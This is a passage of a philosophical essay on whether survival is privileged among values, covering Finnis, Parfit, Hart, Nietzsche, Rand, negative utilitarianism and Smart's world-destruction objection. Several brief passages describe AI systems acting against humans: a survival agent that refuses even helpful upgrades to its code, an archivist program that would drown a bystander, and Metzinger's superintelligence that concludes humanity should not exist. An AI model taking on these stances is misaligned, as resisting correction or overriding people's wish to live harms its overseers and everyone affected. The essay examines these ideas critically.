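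The legal philosopher John Finnis developed this tradition in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) explains that he lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis regards them as the starting points of all practical reasoning and as equally fundamental, so none is merely a means to another. He also thinks it is always wrong to choose to damage a basic good, which rules out suicide. But the same rule protects the other six goods, and it allows a parent to die saving her child, because she doesn't aim at her own death.

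Finnis and his allies think that life is still good for a person who will never regain consciousness. *Human Life as a Basic Good* argues that they can't defend this kind of intrinsic value within their own theory, and that the claim is false if goods are good as parts of a flourishing life. Permanent coma seems to be the hardest case for them because the person can no longer enjoy any of the other six goods.

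| View | Is being alive good in itself? | Is a permanent coma better than death? | Sense of privilege it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Yes, if the person is conscious | No | Normative, in that everyone has some reason to want more conscious life |
| Raz | No, its value depends on what it contains | No | Enabling |
| Aquinas and Finnis | Yes, along with other goods | Yes, according to Finnis | Normative, but other basic goods have the same standing |

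None of these philosophers thinks that a person must put survival above everything else.

### States that people rank below death

Surveys of patients and the public suggest most people don't put survival first either. In *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 seriously ill patients aged 60 or over to compare various conditions with death. About two thirds thought bladder and bowel incontinence would be as bad as death or worse, and a similar share said this about depending on a breathing machine. More than half said it about being confused all the time, depending on a feeding tube, or needing care around the clock.

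Health economists ask more exactly how many years of life people would give up for better health. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public to compare ten years in a given state with a shorter time in full health. They score the state on a scale that sets full health at 1 and being dead at 0. If someone thinks six years in full health would be just as good as the ten years, that state scores 0.6.

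For a state that seems worse than death, interviewers using the newer version imagine ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state. They ask how many healthy years, x, would be just as good if death came straight afterwards. The score is

(x − 10) / 10

If someone would accept seven healthy years instead of ten healthy years followed by ten in poor health, they are willing to give up three healthy years to avoid the decade of poor health, so that state of health scores −0.3.

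Dolan (1997) produced the original set of values for Britain, Devlin and colleagues (2018) produced a later set for England, and Pickard and colleagues (2019) produced one for the United States.

| Study | People surveyed | Possible health states | Share scored below 0 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan | About 3,000 | 243 | About a third | −0.59 |
| Devlin and colleagues | About 1,000 | 3,125 | 5% | −0.29 |
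| Pickard and colleagues | More than 1,000 | 3,125 | 20% | −0.57 |

The two British studies described health differently and used different methods to score states worse than death, so the change in their figures probably doesn't mean that people became much more attached to life in twenty years. Each share also comes from a statistical model of average answers, so a state can score above 0 even if many people would rather die than live in it. But all three studies found some states that people on average ranked below death.

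If the answers are sincere, these people don't treat survival as overriding. But they may still value living for its own sake. A score below 0 means the bad things about a state outweigh everything good about it, including whatever being alive is worth. Both Nagel and Raz would expect some states to score below 0. The surveys don't ask people why they would rather be dead, and some people may be thinking mainly of the burden on their families.

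The answers are also poor predictions of what people will want if they fall ill, because people adapt. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed French patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicate by moving their eyes. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only a few wanted euthanasia. Healthy people asked to imagine this condition would probably expect to be much less happy.

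Patients may know more about the condition than healthy people do, or they may have lowered their expectations. The unhappiest may also have been less likely to reply, and those who had already refused treatment and died could not take part. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that a person is the best judge of whether his life is worth living, though not an infallible one. He adds that the judgement can be partly self-fulfilling, since liking some part of one's life can make it better. If so, a healthy woman who says she would rather die than be paralysed, but wants to live once she is, may have been right both times, because what she cares about may have changed.

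### Whether it has to be me

When people say they want to live, they seem to want *themselves* to continue. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this isn't what matters to them, or at least shouldn't be. He imagined that his own body was fatally injured, along with the brains of his two identical brothers, and that surgeons could transplant his brain into their bodies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

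1. People have survived with half of their brain destroyed. So if surgeons transplanted only one half of Parfit's brain, and the person who woke up had his memories, character and intentions, Parfit would have survived.
2. Suppose the surgeons transplant both halves, one into each brother's body, and both operations succeed. Two people wake up with Parfit's memories, character and intentions.
3. They are two different people, so they can't both be Parfit. Nothing favours one over the other, so neither of them is Parfit.
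4. But Parfit is related to each of them just as he would have been to the single survivor, except that now there is also someone else.
5. That relation gave him everything that mattered when only one half was transplanted. A second success can't turn this into something as bad as death.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person with someone in the future. Normally only one future person is connected to us in this way, so we don't notice that someone could be psychologically continuous with us without being us.

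The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity by saying that two people shared one body before the operation, and that each of them survives it. This is consistent, but it means that the number of people in a hospital bed today can depend on what surgeons do tomorrow. Mark Johnston objected that one strange exception doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. He may be right that people can reasonably care about identity in general. But if someone would be content with the division, identity can't be all she wants when she wants to live.

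The archivist program can accept a successor because the successor would look after the library. Parfit's argument is about the wish to live itself, even in someone who has no task to hand on. Suppose surgeons offer the lexicographer the double transplant when her body fails. If she wants more conscious life connected with her past, the operation gives her two such lives. If she wants to go on existing as the very same person, then on Parfit's account the operation gives her no more than death would.

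Frankfurt's view could support either attitude. He says that love is for a particular thing and accepts no substitute, so a woman who loved *herself* in this way might refuse the transplant. But he also says that what we love is living, and both of the people who woke up would be living. Nagel comes closer to Parfit when he explains why the idea of being frozen and revived centuries later appeals to people. He says that, from the inside, they can regard the later life simply as a continuation of the present one.

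Psychological continuity also depends on connections that can be stronger or weaker. A woman of 30 may share few memories and ambitions with the woman of 90 she will become. Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about a future self when these connections are weaker. If he is right, a wish to live may concern the next few years much more than the distant future, even though the same person would be alive throughout.

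This doesn't rule out a mind having its own continued identity as a terminal goal. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has the goal of keeping its exact code and would refuse even a helpful upgrade. A person could consistently take a similar attitude and refuse the division, but anyone who would accept it with relief wants something other than her own continued identity.

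## What "destructive" means, and by whose standard

A woman who agrees to the double brain transplant may have chosen her own destruction without losing anything she cared about. Whether her choice was destructive depends on what it destroyed and by what standard the loss was bad.

In everyday uses of "destructive", it is often obvious what is being destroyed and whether the speaker objects. Engineers who crash new cars into walls call this destructive testing, and they don't mean it as a criticism. People buy bleach because it destroys bacteria. But people who call a value system destructive usually mean to condemn it, and they seldom explain what it destroys.

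### Four readings

A critic who calls a value system destructive could mean at least four things:

- *Self-ending*: it leads its holder to die.
- *Harmful to others*: it leads its holder to kill others or ruin what is good in their lives.
- *Self-defeating*: its holder achieves its aims less well because of holding or following it.
- *Value-ending*: it leads its holder to remove the conditions under which anyone could value anything.

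When the archivist program floods the machine room to stop a fire, its value system is self-ending. Nobody else dies, the library is safer, and the world still contains many minds that value things.

Suppose the mind that wants only its own survival decides that all other minds are a threat, and kills them. Its value system is as harmful to others as a value system can be. But that value system isn't self-ending, and it isn't self-defeating if the mind was right about the threat. It also isn't value-ending, because one mind is left that values something. A critic who condemns the archivist's values only because the archivist died is using a standard by which this killer's values are better.

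A value system can also defeat itself without killing anyone. A man who wants only his own happiness may keep checking whether he is happy, and never get absorbed in a friendship or a garden. He lives to 90, harms nobody, and is less happy than his neighbours, who wanted other things.

A value-ending system does not have to kill anyone either. Imagine a chemist who wants a world without quarrels. He puts a drug in the water supply that leaves everyone, himself included, healthy but unable to care about anything. The quarrels stop, so he achieves his aim.

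| Case | Self-ending | Harmful to others | Self-defeating | Value-ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archivist floods the machine room | Yes | No | No | No |
| A mind survives by killing everyone else | No | Yes | No | No |
| A man pursues only his own happiness | No | No | Yes | No |
| The chemist drugs the water | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The last mind in the universe, wanting nothing more, switches itself off | Yes | No | No | Yes |

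These answers depend on circumstances as well as values. If a night porter were asleep in the machine room, the archivist would flood it anyway, because nothing in its utility function counts against drowning him. The same value system would then be harmful to others.

The value-ending reading needs a further standard, even though it concerns the loss of everything that anyone could care about. People who want the future to contain people have an excellent reason to stop the chemist, but once everyone has drunk the water, nobody minds. To say that the result is still bad, we have to think, as Moore did about the unseen beautiful world, that things can be good or bad when nobody is left to care.

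Someone who accepts Rand's derivation of value from life might reply that the chemist contradicts himself, because he destroys what made his own goal possible. But he only needed to be able to care about that goal until the drug was in the water. And even if it is good in itself that some minds value things, this doesn't favour any particular mind, and it could be a reason for one mind to die so that two others could live.

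### Hart on harm and the wish to live

Perhaps words like "harm" and "destructive" already contain a standard, so we don't need to look for one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) made this kind of argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, while explaining what was sensible in the old theory of natural law. On that theory, everything has a proper end. Acorns regularly grow into oaks and regularly rot, but only an oak is what an acorn *ought* to become.

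Hart rejected the theory but thought that part of it survives in how we talk. We say that the heart has a function, for example, but not that the function of a cancer is to kill, although that is what it regularly does. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people, most of the time, want to go on living. This is a "mere contingent fact which could be otherwise".
2. Words such as "danger", "safety", "harm", "benefit", "need" and "disease" describe things and judge them at the same time, by how they contribute to survival.
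3. If we took away the general wish to live, we could not keep these words as they are.
4. So survival has a special status in human thought, even though nothing required people to want it.

These words use a standard that comes from people in general, so they can apply to someone who doesn't share it. Hart says that food is a human need even for those who refuse it because they wish to die. A prisoner on hunger strike is harming himself, and he would agree, since the harm is what puts pressure on the government. But he can still think he is right to continue.

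It is also doubtful that the words depend on survival in particular. Arthritis harms a pianist even if it doesn't shorten her life, and damp is a danger to paintings, which were never alive. Hart could say that these uses extend an older one about staying alive. That may be true, but if the words can be extended like this, they seem to require only some aim. A society of archivist programs with its own language might call damp dangerous, mould a disease and a fireproof door safe. If a program outlived its books, the others would not say it had escaped harm.

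Hart had a simpler argument that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Anyone who asks how people should live together is assuming that, generally speaking, they aim to live. The subject is arrangements for continued existence, he writes, "not with those of a suicide club". Given this aim and a few obvious facts, he thought that every lasting society must have certain rules:

- People can easily injure one another, so they need rules against violence.
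- They are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long and all have reason to compromise.
- Their concern for others is real but limited, so rules of restraint are both necessary and possible.
- Food and shelter are scarce, so they need some form of property, and rules about promises so that they can trade.
- Some people will be tempted to cheat, so the others need a way to punish them.

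None of these facts is a necessary truth. Some animals have shells that protect them from their own kind, and Hart notes that if people became as invulnerable to each other, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. The aim could also differ. Archivist programs whose aim was to preserve a library would need rules about naked flames, but they would have little use for a rule against deletion if they could restore each other from backups in seconds.

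Hart therefore describes such conclusions as true only as long as human beings and their world keep their main features. On this view, survival has a special place in discussions among beings who wish to live, but people have no grounds for saying that a different kind of mind must share that wish.

He also separates reasons from causes. Perhaps no society can maintain a moral code unless parents feed their infants in a certain way. That would help explain why a society has a code, but it would not be anyone's reason for having one. Rand's critics made much the same point about being alive as a condition of valuing anything.

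### Values that defeat themselves

A critic can avoid arguing about standards by judging a value system by its holder's own. Parfit (1984) explained in *Reasons and Persons* that calling a theory self-defeating is an unusual objection because it needs no outside assumptions. The objection is that the theory fails in its own terms. He applied this test to theories about what people have reason to do, but it works equally well for value systems, because it measures how well people achieve the aims they are supposed to have.

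Parfit calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating when trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. In the cases that interested him, people do worse because they have a certain disposition, not because they do the wrong thing. For example, a man's car breaks down in a desert at night, and he offers the only other driver a large reward, payable at his house, for taking him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. The other driver can see that he won't pay once he is home, and leaves him there.

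Suppose, in a survival version of the example, that the man wants only to stay alive, that the desert will kill him by noon, and that the driver's price for the ride is half of the heart medicine the man keeps at home. Once home, the man wouldn't hand it over, because doing so would shorten his life. The driver knows this and leaves him behind, and the man dies because he cares only about survival.

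Parfit doesn't think such cases refute a theory. If the man should do whatever is best for himself, then he should also make himself trustworthy if he can. If he can but doesn't, the theory isn't at fault, just as a doctor isn't at fault if a patient refuses her advice to move to a healthier climate and dies. And if the man can't change, the result is bad luck. Parfit imagines that Satan arranges for belief in the best moral theory, whichever that is, to have terrible effects by that theory's own standard. It would still be the best theory, though people would be better off not believing it.

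A theory is *directly* self-defeating when successfully following it makes people achieve its aims less well. This can't happen to a single mind whose aims stay the same, because following its aims successfully just means taking whichever available action achieves them best. Such a mind may still fall short of its aims because it is unlucky, is badly informed, or has a disposition that hinders it.

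It can happen to a group, however. One of Parfit's examples is a line of soldiers, each of whom is safer if he runs, although more of them die if all run than if none do. Suppose that each of 100 soldiers wants only to survive, and that his chances are these:

| | The others stand | The others run |
|---|---|---|
| He stands | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| He runs | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each of them is safer if he runs, whatever the others do. Because they all put survival first, they all run, and about 60 survive instead of 90, which makes each of them less likely to survive.

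The result would be different if they all wanted as many of the 100 as possible to live. If running raises a man's own chance of living by 0.05 but lowers that of each of the other 99 by 0.003, the others lose about 0.3 in total, so he stands. Parfit shows that when people share a common aim like this, following it can't be directly self-defeating. They may still fail to co-ordinate: if everyone else has already fled, a man who stays may save nobody, so he might as well run too. But following the aim doesn't rule out the best outcome, because they would also be following it if they all stood.

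Whether the soldiers' self-interest is at fault depends on whether they treat it as a theory of individual rationality or as a morality. Parfit says that a theory of what it is rational for one person to do need not succeed for a group. Each soldier who ran did the best he could for himself, and was harmed because others did the same. But most people think morality should tell us how we should *all* act, so if self-interest is treated as a morality, its failure for the group counts against it. In another of Parfit's examples, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, as ordinary morality permits and perhaps requires, they save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising for such cases, but he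 also thought parents should go on loving their children even if that sometimes makes the better choice impossible.

These failures are quite different from what happens when success ends the holder. Let F be how well the holders' aims turn out if they follow their value system, and N how well they turn out if they don't. The system is self-defeating when

F < N

For the archivist in the fire, F is 0.99 and N is 0.90, so its values are not self-defeating even though it destroys itself.

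Parfit draws a similar distinction about belief. He calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, its followers should make themselves believe something else. If they succeeded, nobody would believe the theory any more, but its aims would be better achieved, so it would not have failed. We can think of a self-ending value system in the same way. It ends up with no holders, which is a failure only if having holders was one of its aims or was needed to achieve them.

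Staying alive is often necessary to serve an aim. Parfit worried that if everyone had abandoned a theory and forgotten why, nobody would notice when the beliefs that replaced it became disastrous, so he suggested that a few people should keep believing it as a precaution. Similarly, if every archivist destroyed itself to stop one fire, none would be left to stop the next. So when people die for an aim that needs constant attention, we may reasonably suspect that they have miscalculated, but we would have to check whether the library was worse off as a result.

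A value system can pass the test and still be bad. As Parfit puts it, "Many bad theories do not condemn themselves." For example, the mind that killed everyone else got exactly what it wanted.

### From "destructive" to "mistaken"

People often move from a value system's effect on its holders to a verdict on the values. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. People who hold this value system tend to die because of it.
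2. A value system that leads its holders to die is destructive.
3. So this value system is destructive.
4. A destructive value system is mistaken.
5. So this value system is mistaken.

If we treat premise 2 as a definition, step 3 follows from premise 1. But "destructive" must have the same meaning in premise 4, so premise 4 means that any value system that leads its holders to die is mistaken. The values of firefighters would then be mistaken, since some firefighters die because they think strangers are worth saving. It would also be hard to limit the claim to a few value systems, because almost everything people care about kills some of them, including climbing mountains, riding motorcycles and having children. Premise 4 sounds plausible mainly because "destructive" also suggests murder and ruin, but the argument hasn't shown that these value systems lead to either.

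To justify calling these values destructive, a critic might claim that a mind without the goal of survival is making a mistake. This would count against the archivist but not the firefighters, who want to live but want other things as well, so the critic must also say how much survival should weigh. If it should outweigh everything, the firefighters are wrong. Otherwise, we have to compare what they died for with what they lost. Most of us would think that a man who drowned trying to rescue his hat had made a mistake, because a hat is worth much less than a life. Calling his values destructive doesn't help us make that comparison.

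Or the critic might appeal to something the holders already accept, which requires no claim about what every mind should want. In Parfit's example, poor fishermen each catch as much as they can to feed their own children. The stocks fall, and all the children go hungrier than they would if everyone held back. If families begin to starve, a critic can tell the fishermen that their way of putting their own children first is destructive, and they have good reason to listen because they want their families to live. She can also recommend Parfit's solution, which is that each fisherman should limit his catch if he believes that enough others will. "Enough" here means the smallest number whose restraint would leave their own children better fed than if nobody had held back.

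She might instead object to what a value system does to other people. This is often the best objection, but it would be just as strong if the system's holders lived to be 100. It also doesn't require her to find a mistake in their reasoning. The victims of the mind that kills everyone else have reason enough to stop it, whether or not it has made a mistake by its own standards.

### Among people who want to live

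People ordinarily call things destructive without adding any of these premises, and they are usually right to leave them out. A doctor who tells a patient that his drinking is destroying his liver doesn't need to prove that people ought to want to live, because the patient came to see her wanting to live. Likewise, an engineer who reports that a bridge is unsafe gives everyone who wants to reach the other side enough reason not to cross it.

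The same is true when people discuss values. Suppose the parents in a town are deciding what its schools should teach, and someone shows that one proposal would lead many of the children to die young. She doesn't first have to settle whether survival is special, because the parents are looking for values their children can live by. On Hart's view, her argument isn't really missing a premise, because the discussion already assumes the wish to live. Someone who asked what was wrong with dying young would be changing the subject, as he would if he asked a chess coach what was wrong with losing.

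People who want to live also have some reason to be wary of those who don't. Hart remarks that rules of restraint would be impossible among devils who were ready to destroy others whatever happened to themselves. Threats of punishment work only on people who mind being punished, so someone who is both hostile and indifferent to his own death is unusually hard to stop. This may be one reason why people so easily assume that "self-ending" means "harmful to others". But the danger depends on hostility as well as indifference, so a firefighter who risks her life doesn't pose it to her neighbours.

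The shared wish to live supports the criticism only if the speakers count everyone who has that wish. Hart recalls a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck, asked whether an explosion on a steamboat hurt anyone, says no, and adds that it killed a Black man. Aunt Sally replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. Enslaved people wanted to live as much as anyone, but their owners used "hurt" in a way that left them out. A slave-owning society could therefore pride itself on protecting life while being extremely destructive of enslaved people's lives.

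Sharing the wish doesn't settle how strong it should be, either. The parent who pushes her child out of the way of a truck would agree with the doctor about drink and with the engineer about the bridge. If someone told her that what she was about to do was destructive, he would be giving her a reason she had already weighed against her child's life.

Some people do not share the wish to live, or doubt that it deserves the trust we place in it. A philosopher who argues that it would be better to want less of life, or none of it, is questioning what the doctor and her patient take for granted. A critic who replies only that the philosopher's values are destructive is telling him that they conflict with the wish to live, which he already knows.

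## Value systems accused of being against life

When a philosopher argued that life isn't worth wanting, Friedrich Nietzsche usually asked what was wrong with the philosopher instead of examining his reasons. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he remarks that the wisest men of every age have judged life to be no good. Socrates, for example, said as he died that he owed a rooster to Asclepius, the god of healing, as if life were a long illness and death the cure. Nietzsche suggests that these wise men agreed because they were ill, though people once took their agreement as evidence that they were at least partly right.

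Later writers made similar accusations against altruists and people who think only suffering matters. These writers did not all mean the same thing by "life" or by being against it.

### Nietzsche on denying life

Nietzsche held that an "instinct of life" governs every healthy morality, while an unhealthy one condemns that instinct. He thought nearly every morality taught so far was unhealthy. His main example is the Christian church, which saw that passions can do harm and tried to remove them altogether, like a dentist who pulls out teeth so they won't ache. He thought the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had stated the same ideal openly by recommending that people deny the will to live.

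Nietzsche used the word "life" for something other than survival. He contrasts ascending life, in which people are strong enough to trust their instincts, with declining life, in which they have to fight those instincts. He says that inner conflict keeps people fruitful, and that anyone who renounces war has renounced "the great life". He also recommends dying proudly when it is no longer possible to live proudly. So he might say that an explorer who died in the ice at 40 had affirmed life and that a monk who lived quietly to 90 had denied it.

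Nietzsche thought that even life-denying values help people survive. In an 1887 essay, he calls the ascetic's life a self-contradiction, because the ascetic uses his strength to block the sources of that strength, but then argues that the contradiction is only apparent. In his account, sick and exhausted people are always close to giving up, and a priest keeps them going by telling them that they suffer because they have sinned. This gives their pain a meaning and directs their resentment at themselves. The priest longs to be in another world, but his longing makes him work to improve conditions for his followers in this one.

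If Nietzsche is right, the ascetic ideal preserves the lives of those who hold it. His complaint is closer to the charge that it harms others. He feared that the sick would make the healthy ashamed of their good fortune, and he thought the healthy had a far greater right to exist. Many readers will reject that ranking, and nothing in biology requires them to accept it. His complaint rests on a preference for strength and growth, for which he would sacrifice survival.

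Nietzsche's view of judgements about life also makes it hard to see how he can make the charge at all. He says that "the value of life cannot be estimated". The living can't estimate it because they are an interested party, and the dead can't "for a different reason". He adds that judgements for or against life can never be true and are worth attention only as symptoms. If so, someone who says yes to life is no more correct than someone who says no.

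Nietzsche seems to accept this. He writes that when a living person condemns life, the question of whether the condemnation is justified does not even arise. So we can read "life-denying" as a diagnosis. A doctor can report that a patient has lost his appetite without claiming the patient is wrong about the food. The report worries the patient only if he wants to be well, and Nietzsche's diagnosis likewise matters only to people who want the kind of health he admired. He often writes as though speaking for such people, as when he says that "we" make it a point of honour to be affirmers.

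Nietzsche's reason for thinking that nobody can judge life is weaker than his diagnosis. The living are an interested party, which would disqualify them as judges in a court, but an interested party can still be right. A tenant who wants his rent reduced may be right that his flat is damp. A sick person's judgement can also be true. And if Nietzsche's argument did work, it would count equally against people who say that life is supremely valuable, because they are alive too.

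### Rand on altruism and death

Rand meant survival when she accused her opponents of being against life. She said altruism "holds death as its ultimate goal and standard of value". She defined it as the doctrine that people have no right to exist for their own sake, that serving others is the only justification for their lives, and that self-sacrifice is their highest duty. She thought religious moralists, moralists who appeal to the good of society, and those who base ethics on personal feeling all taught versions of it, and disagreed only about who should be sacrificed to whom.

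Death is not the altruist's standard, because if it were, a rescue would be better when the rescuer died. Suppose two swimmers each pull a child out of a river, and one of them drowns doing so. An altruist will admire both swimmers and wish that both had lived. He will see nothing to admire in a third swimmer who drowns himself after both children are safe.

John Stuart Mill had already explained the altruist's position in the nineteenth century, in *Utilitarianism*. He accepted that people can give up their own greatest good for the good of others, but denied that sacrifice is good in itself. He considered a sacrifice wasted if it didn't add to total happiness. That total includes the happiness of the person making the sacrifice, who should be as impartial between himself and others as a kindly spectator. On Mill's view, if one person dies to save five, the death is a loss that the five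 lives outweigh.

Rand names Mill among the philosophers she is attacking, but her definition fits him badly. It would fit someone who gave their own life no weight, a view with a serious defect. Suppose two people who hold it are in the water with one life jacket. Each insists that the other take it, and both drown. Their values are self-defeating for the pair, like those of the soldiers who all ran, but death was never their goal, since each wanted the other to live. Two followers of Mill could toss a coin for the jacket, because Mill gives a person's own happiness the same weight as anyone else's.

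In a later essay, "The Ethics of Emergencies", Rand allowed that a man might be willing to die to save the woman he loves, because life without her could be unbearable. She could say the same about the parent who pushes her child clear of the truck, but she would object if the parent did it for a stranger who meant nothing to her. The parent dies in both cases, so the dispute with altruists is about whose good gives a person reasons to act. To win it, Rand needs her claim that each person's own life is that person's ultimate value, and her argument for that claim doesn't succeed. Without that claim, she has shown only what altruists already know, that altruism sometimes leads to the altruist's death.

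She also called Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia monuments to the idea that individuals should serve society. This accusation is about harm to others and doesn't depend on giving survival any special standing. Mill could make the same accusation, because those governments caused enormous misery. But critics would have to show that concern for other people led to the killing, and not just that rulers found it useful to demand sacrifices. In her lecture, Rand asserts this connection without arguing for it.

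### The ruler with a painless weapon

Mill wanted people to increase happiness as well as reduce suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that ethics would be clearer if we demanded only the elimination of suffering. Negative utilitarianism turns this demand into a complete moral theory. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less suffering.

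R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), raised what became the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and the theory therefore gives the ruler a duty to use it. Popper had other principles, including opposition to tyranny, which the ruler would presumably violate, but Smart thought anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to override them. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published the same objection in 1955, against a theory he held himself.

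Smart says that we would regard the ruler's act as "wicked", and that a utilitarian could defend this verdict by pointing to the enjoyment and happiness that many of the victims would have had. The complaint that the act kills people is different from the complaint that it leaves the world without anyone in it. The table separates the two, ignoring other animals for simplicity.

| Case | Does anyone kill people? | Does the world end up empty? |
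|---|---|---|
| The ruler uses the weapon | Yes | Yes |
| The ruler kills everyone and puts happier beings in their place | Yes | No |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | No | Yes |
| People have fewer children, and happier beings gradually take over | No | No |

If someone is appalled by both of the ruler's acts but not by the other cases, they object to killing. Someone who also regrets the third case thinks an empty world is bad. Only a person who objects to all four seems to want humans in particular to continue, however happy their successors would be.

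There is a strong objection to killing even if survival is one goal among many, because the ruler's victims want to live, or want things they can get only by living, and he takes this from them without asking. Smart objects to an empty world because happiness would be lost, so his objection doesn't require survival to be privileged either. He comes closer to privileging existence in a footnote, where he suggests that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it. But he finds the metaphysics of this feeling "odd".

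### Killing everyone and replacing them

Philosophers who use Smart's argument often prefer traditional utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness minus suffering. Knutsson replies that their theory has the same problem. Suppose a ruler has these options, with happiness and suffering measured in the same units:

| What the ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
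|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills everyone and replaces them | 200 | 90 | 110 |

A negative utilitarian would choose to kill everyone, because that reduces suffering to 0. A traditional utilitarian would choose to kill everyone and replace them, because that gives the highest total, 110. If the only options were to replace everyone or leave them alone, the negative utilitarian would leave them alone, because replacing them would raise suffering from 40 to 90.

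The problem remains even if people already live in paradise. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill them all to prevent one brief, mild pain, and traditional utilitarianism implies the same, even if none of them ever suffered, if this made room for slightly happier beings. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected traditional utilitarianism partly because of such replacement cases. Knutsson says philosophers have since kept using the argument against negative utilitarianism but have mostly forgotten the one against traditional utilitarianism.

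Utilitarians of both kinds can reply that such killing would almost never be the best option in practice. If humans died out, more wild animals might live and suffer, and even if all creatures that suffer died, others could evolve. A plan to replace everyone with happier beings could also go badly wrong. Utilitarians can also say that good people should develop a character that makes them incapable of mass killing. Knutsson answers that under either theory the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results. He doesn't think these replies help one side more than the other.

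Knutsson does think that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and shooting a person who is about to attack others. Neither is very similar to the ruler's case. The animal is killed for its own sake, and the attacker is the source of the danger, but most of the ruler's victims threaten nobody and would rather live. Knutsson may still be right about the comparison, since the victims of replacement have the same complaint and die for the sake of beings who would not otherwise have existed.

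His parallel works well as an answer to traditional utilitarians who object to killing. It doesn't help against someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed whatever the consequences, because that person can reject both theories. It also leaves the objection about the empty world largely unanswered, since the traditional utilitarian in the example ends up with a world full of happy beings.

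Knutsson's separate answer to that objection is that there is no happiness to lose. When he examines his own experience, including moments of great success, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He accepts that other people describe their experience differently, and says he is unsure what more anyone can say to settle the matter. Most people would probably insist that they have felt better than neutral. If they are right, the empty world lacks something good, though it may still be better than a world full of misery.

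### Whether an empty world is as good as a peaceful one

Some people who share Knutsson's outlook hold "minimalist" views of value, on which the best possible world is one without problems. They reply that presenting an empty world as their ideal is misleading. On their view, an inhabited world where nobody suffers or has any unmet need is exactly as good as an empty one, because neither contains anything bad. They can therefore join people who would hate to see the world end in working towards peaceful lives.

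The reply makes the view seem somewhat less fanatical, but a single headache in the peaceful world would break the tie and make the empty world better by the minimalist's standard. Even if the worlds are tied, a minimalist who judges acts only by how much suffering results must accept that the ruler would be permitted, though not required, to use his weapon on the peaceful world.

Minimalists accept that they would prefer an empty world to one with a single headache. They add that we may dislike this conclusion because of a bias towards leaving things as they are. To correct for this bias, they ask us to imagine that nothing exists yet and that we can choose whether to create a world, which we wouldn't belong to or be affected by. If creating it would cause someone to suffer and not creating it would deprive nobody, they see no reason to create it.

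This test is useful because nobody dies if we refrain, which isolates the question about the empty world, but it is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Someone who would gladly create a billion happy lives even if doing so also caused one headache will think an empty world is missing something, even though nobody is there to miss it. The minimalist will say that an absence isn't a problem if it troubles nobody. They disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering, and neither has to claim that survival is special. If the world would contain agonising torture as well as happiness, many people who don't share the minimalist's theory would also hesitate to create it.

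In practice, minimalists have strong reasons to oppose violence. People who want to reduce suffering need the help of others, and they won't get it if they seem to be planning everyone's death. An attempt to end all life could also fail and leave the survivors in a much harsher world. But these reasons depend on circumstances, and they don't apply in Smart's example, where the weapon is painless and certain to work.

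Another way to avoid a duty to end all sentient life is to change what the theory counts as bad. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism for this purpose, making value depend on needs instead of pleasure and pain. If people have needs that a painless death would frustrate, such as a need to decide for themselves how their lives go, a ruler who kills them painlessly harms them even though they feel nothing. But such a theory still gives no obvious reason to object if everyone freely decides not to have children.

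### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The ruler kills people who disagree with him. Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an adviser who might be right to think that they are mistaken. Anti-natalists think that coming into existence is bad, and that people should therefore not have children. Metzinger's adviser is a superintelligent machine that knows far more than humans do, reasons better about ethics, and sincerely wants to help them. It reaches its conclusion roughly as follows:

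1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and almost none of them have lives in which the good at least balances the bad.
2. Suffering isn't simply the opposite of happiness. It brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. People already believe that helping someone who suffers is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
3. So people's own values, properly understood, put reducing suffering before increasing happiness.
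4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

The machine also knows that humans can't accept this conclusion, because evolution has given them what Metzinger calls an existence bias. In the German version (2017), he calls this a firmly anchored "survival drive" and connects it with the Buddhist idea of a thirst for existence. The story ends when the machine "decides to act benevolently", and Metzinger doesn't say what it does. He does say that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone, and that their position implies a peaceful end to humanity.

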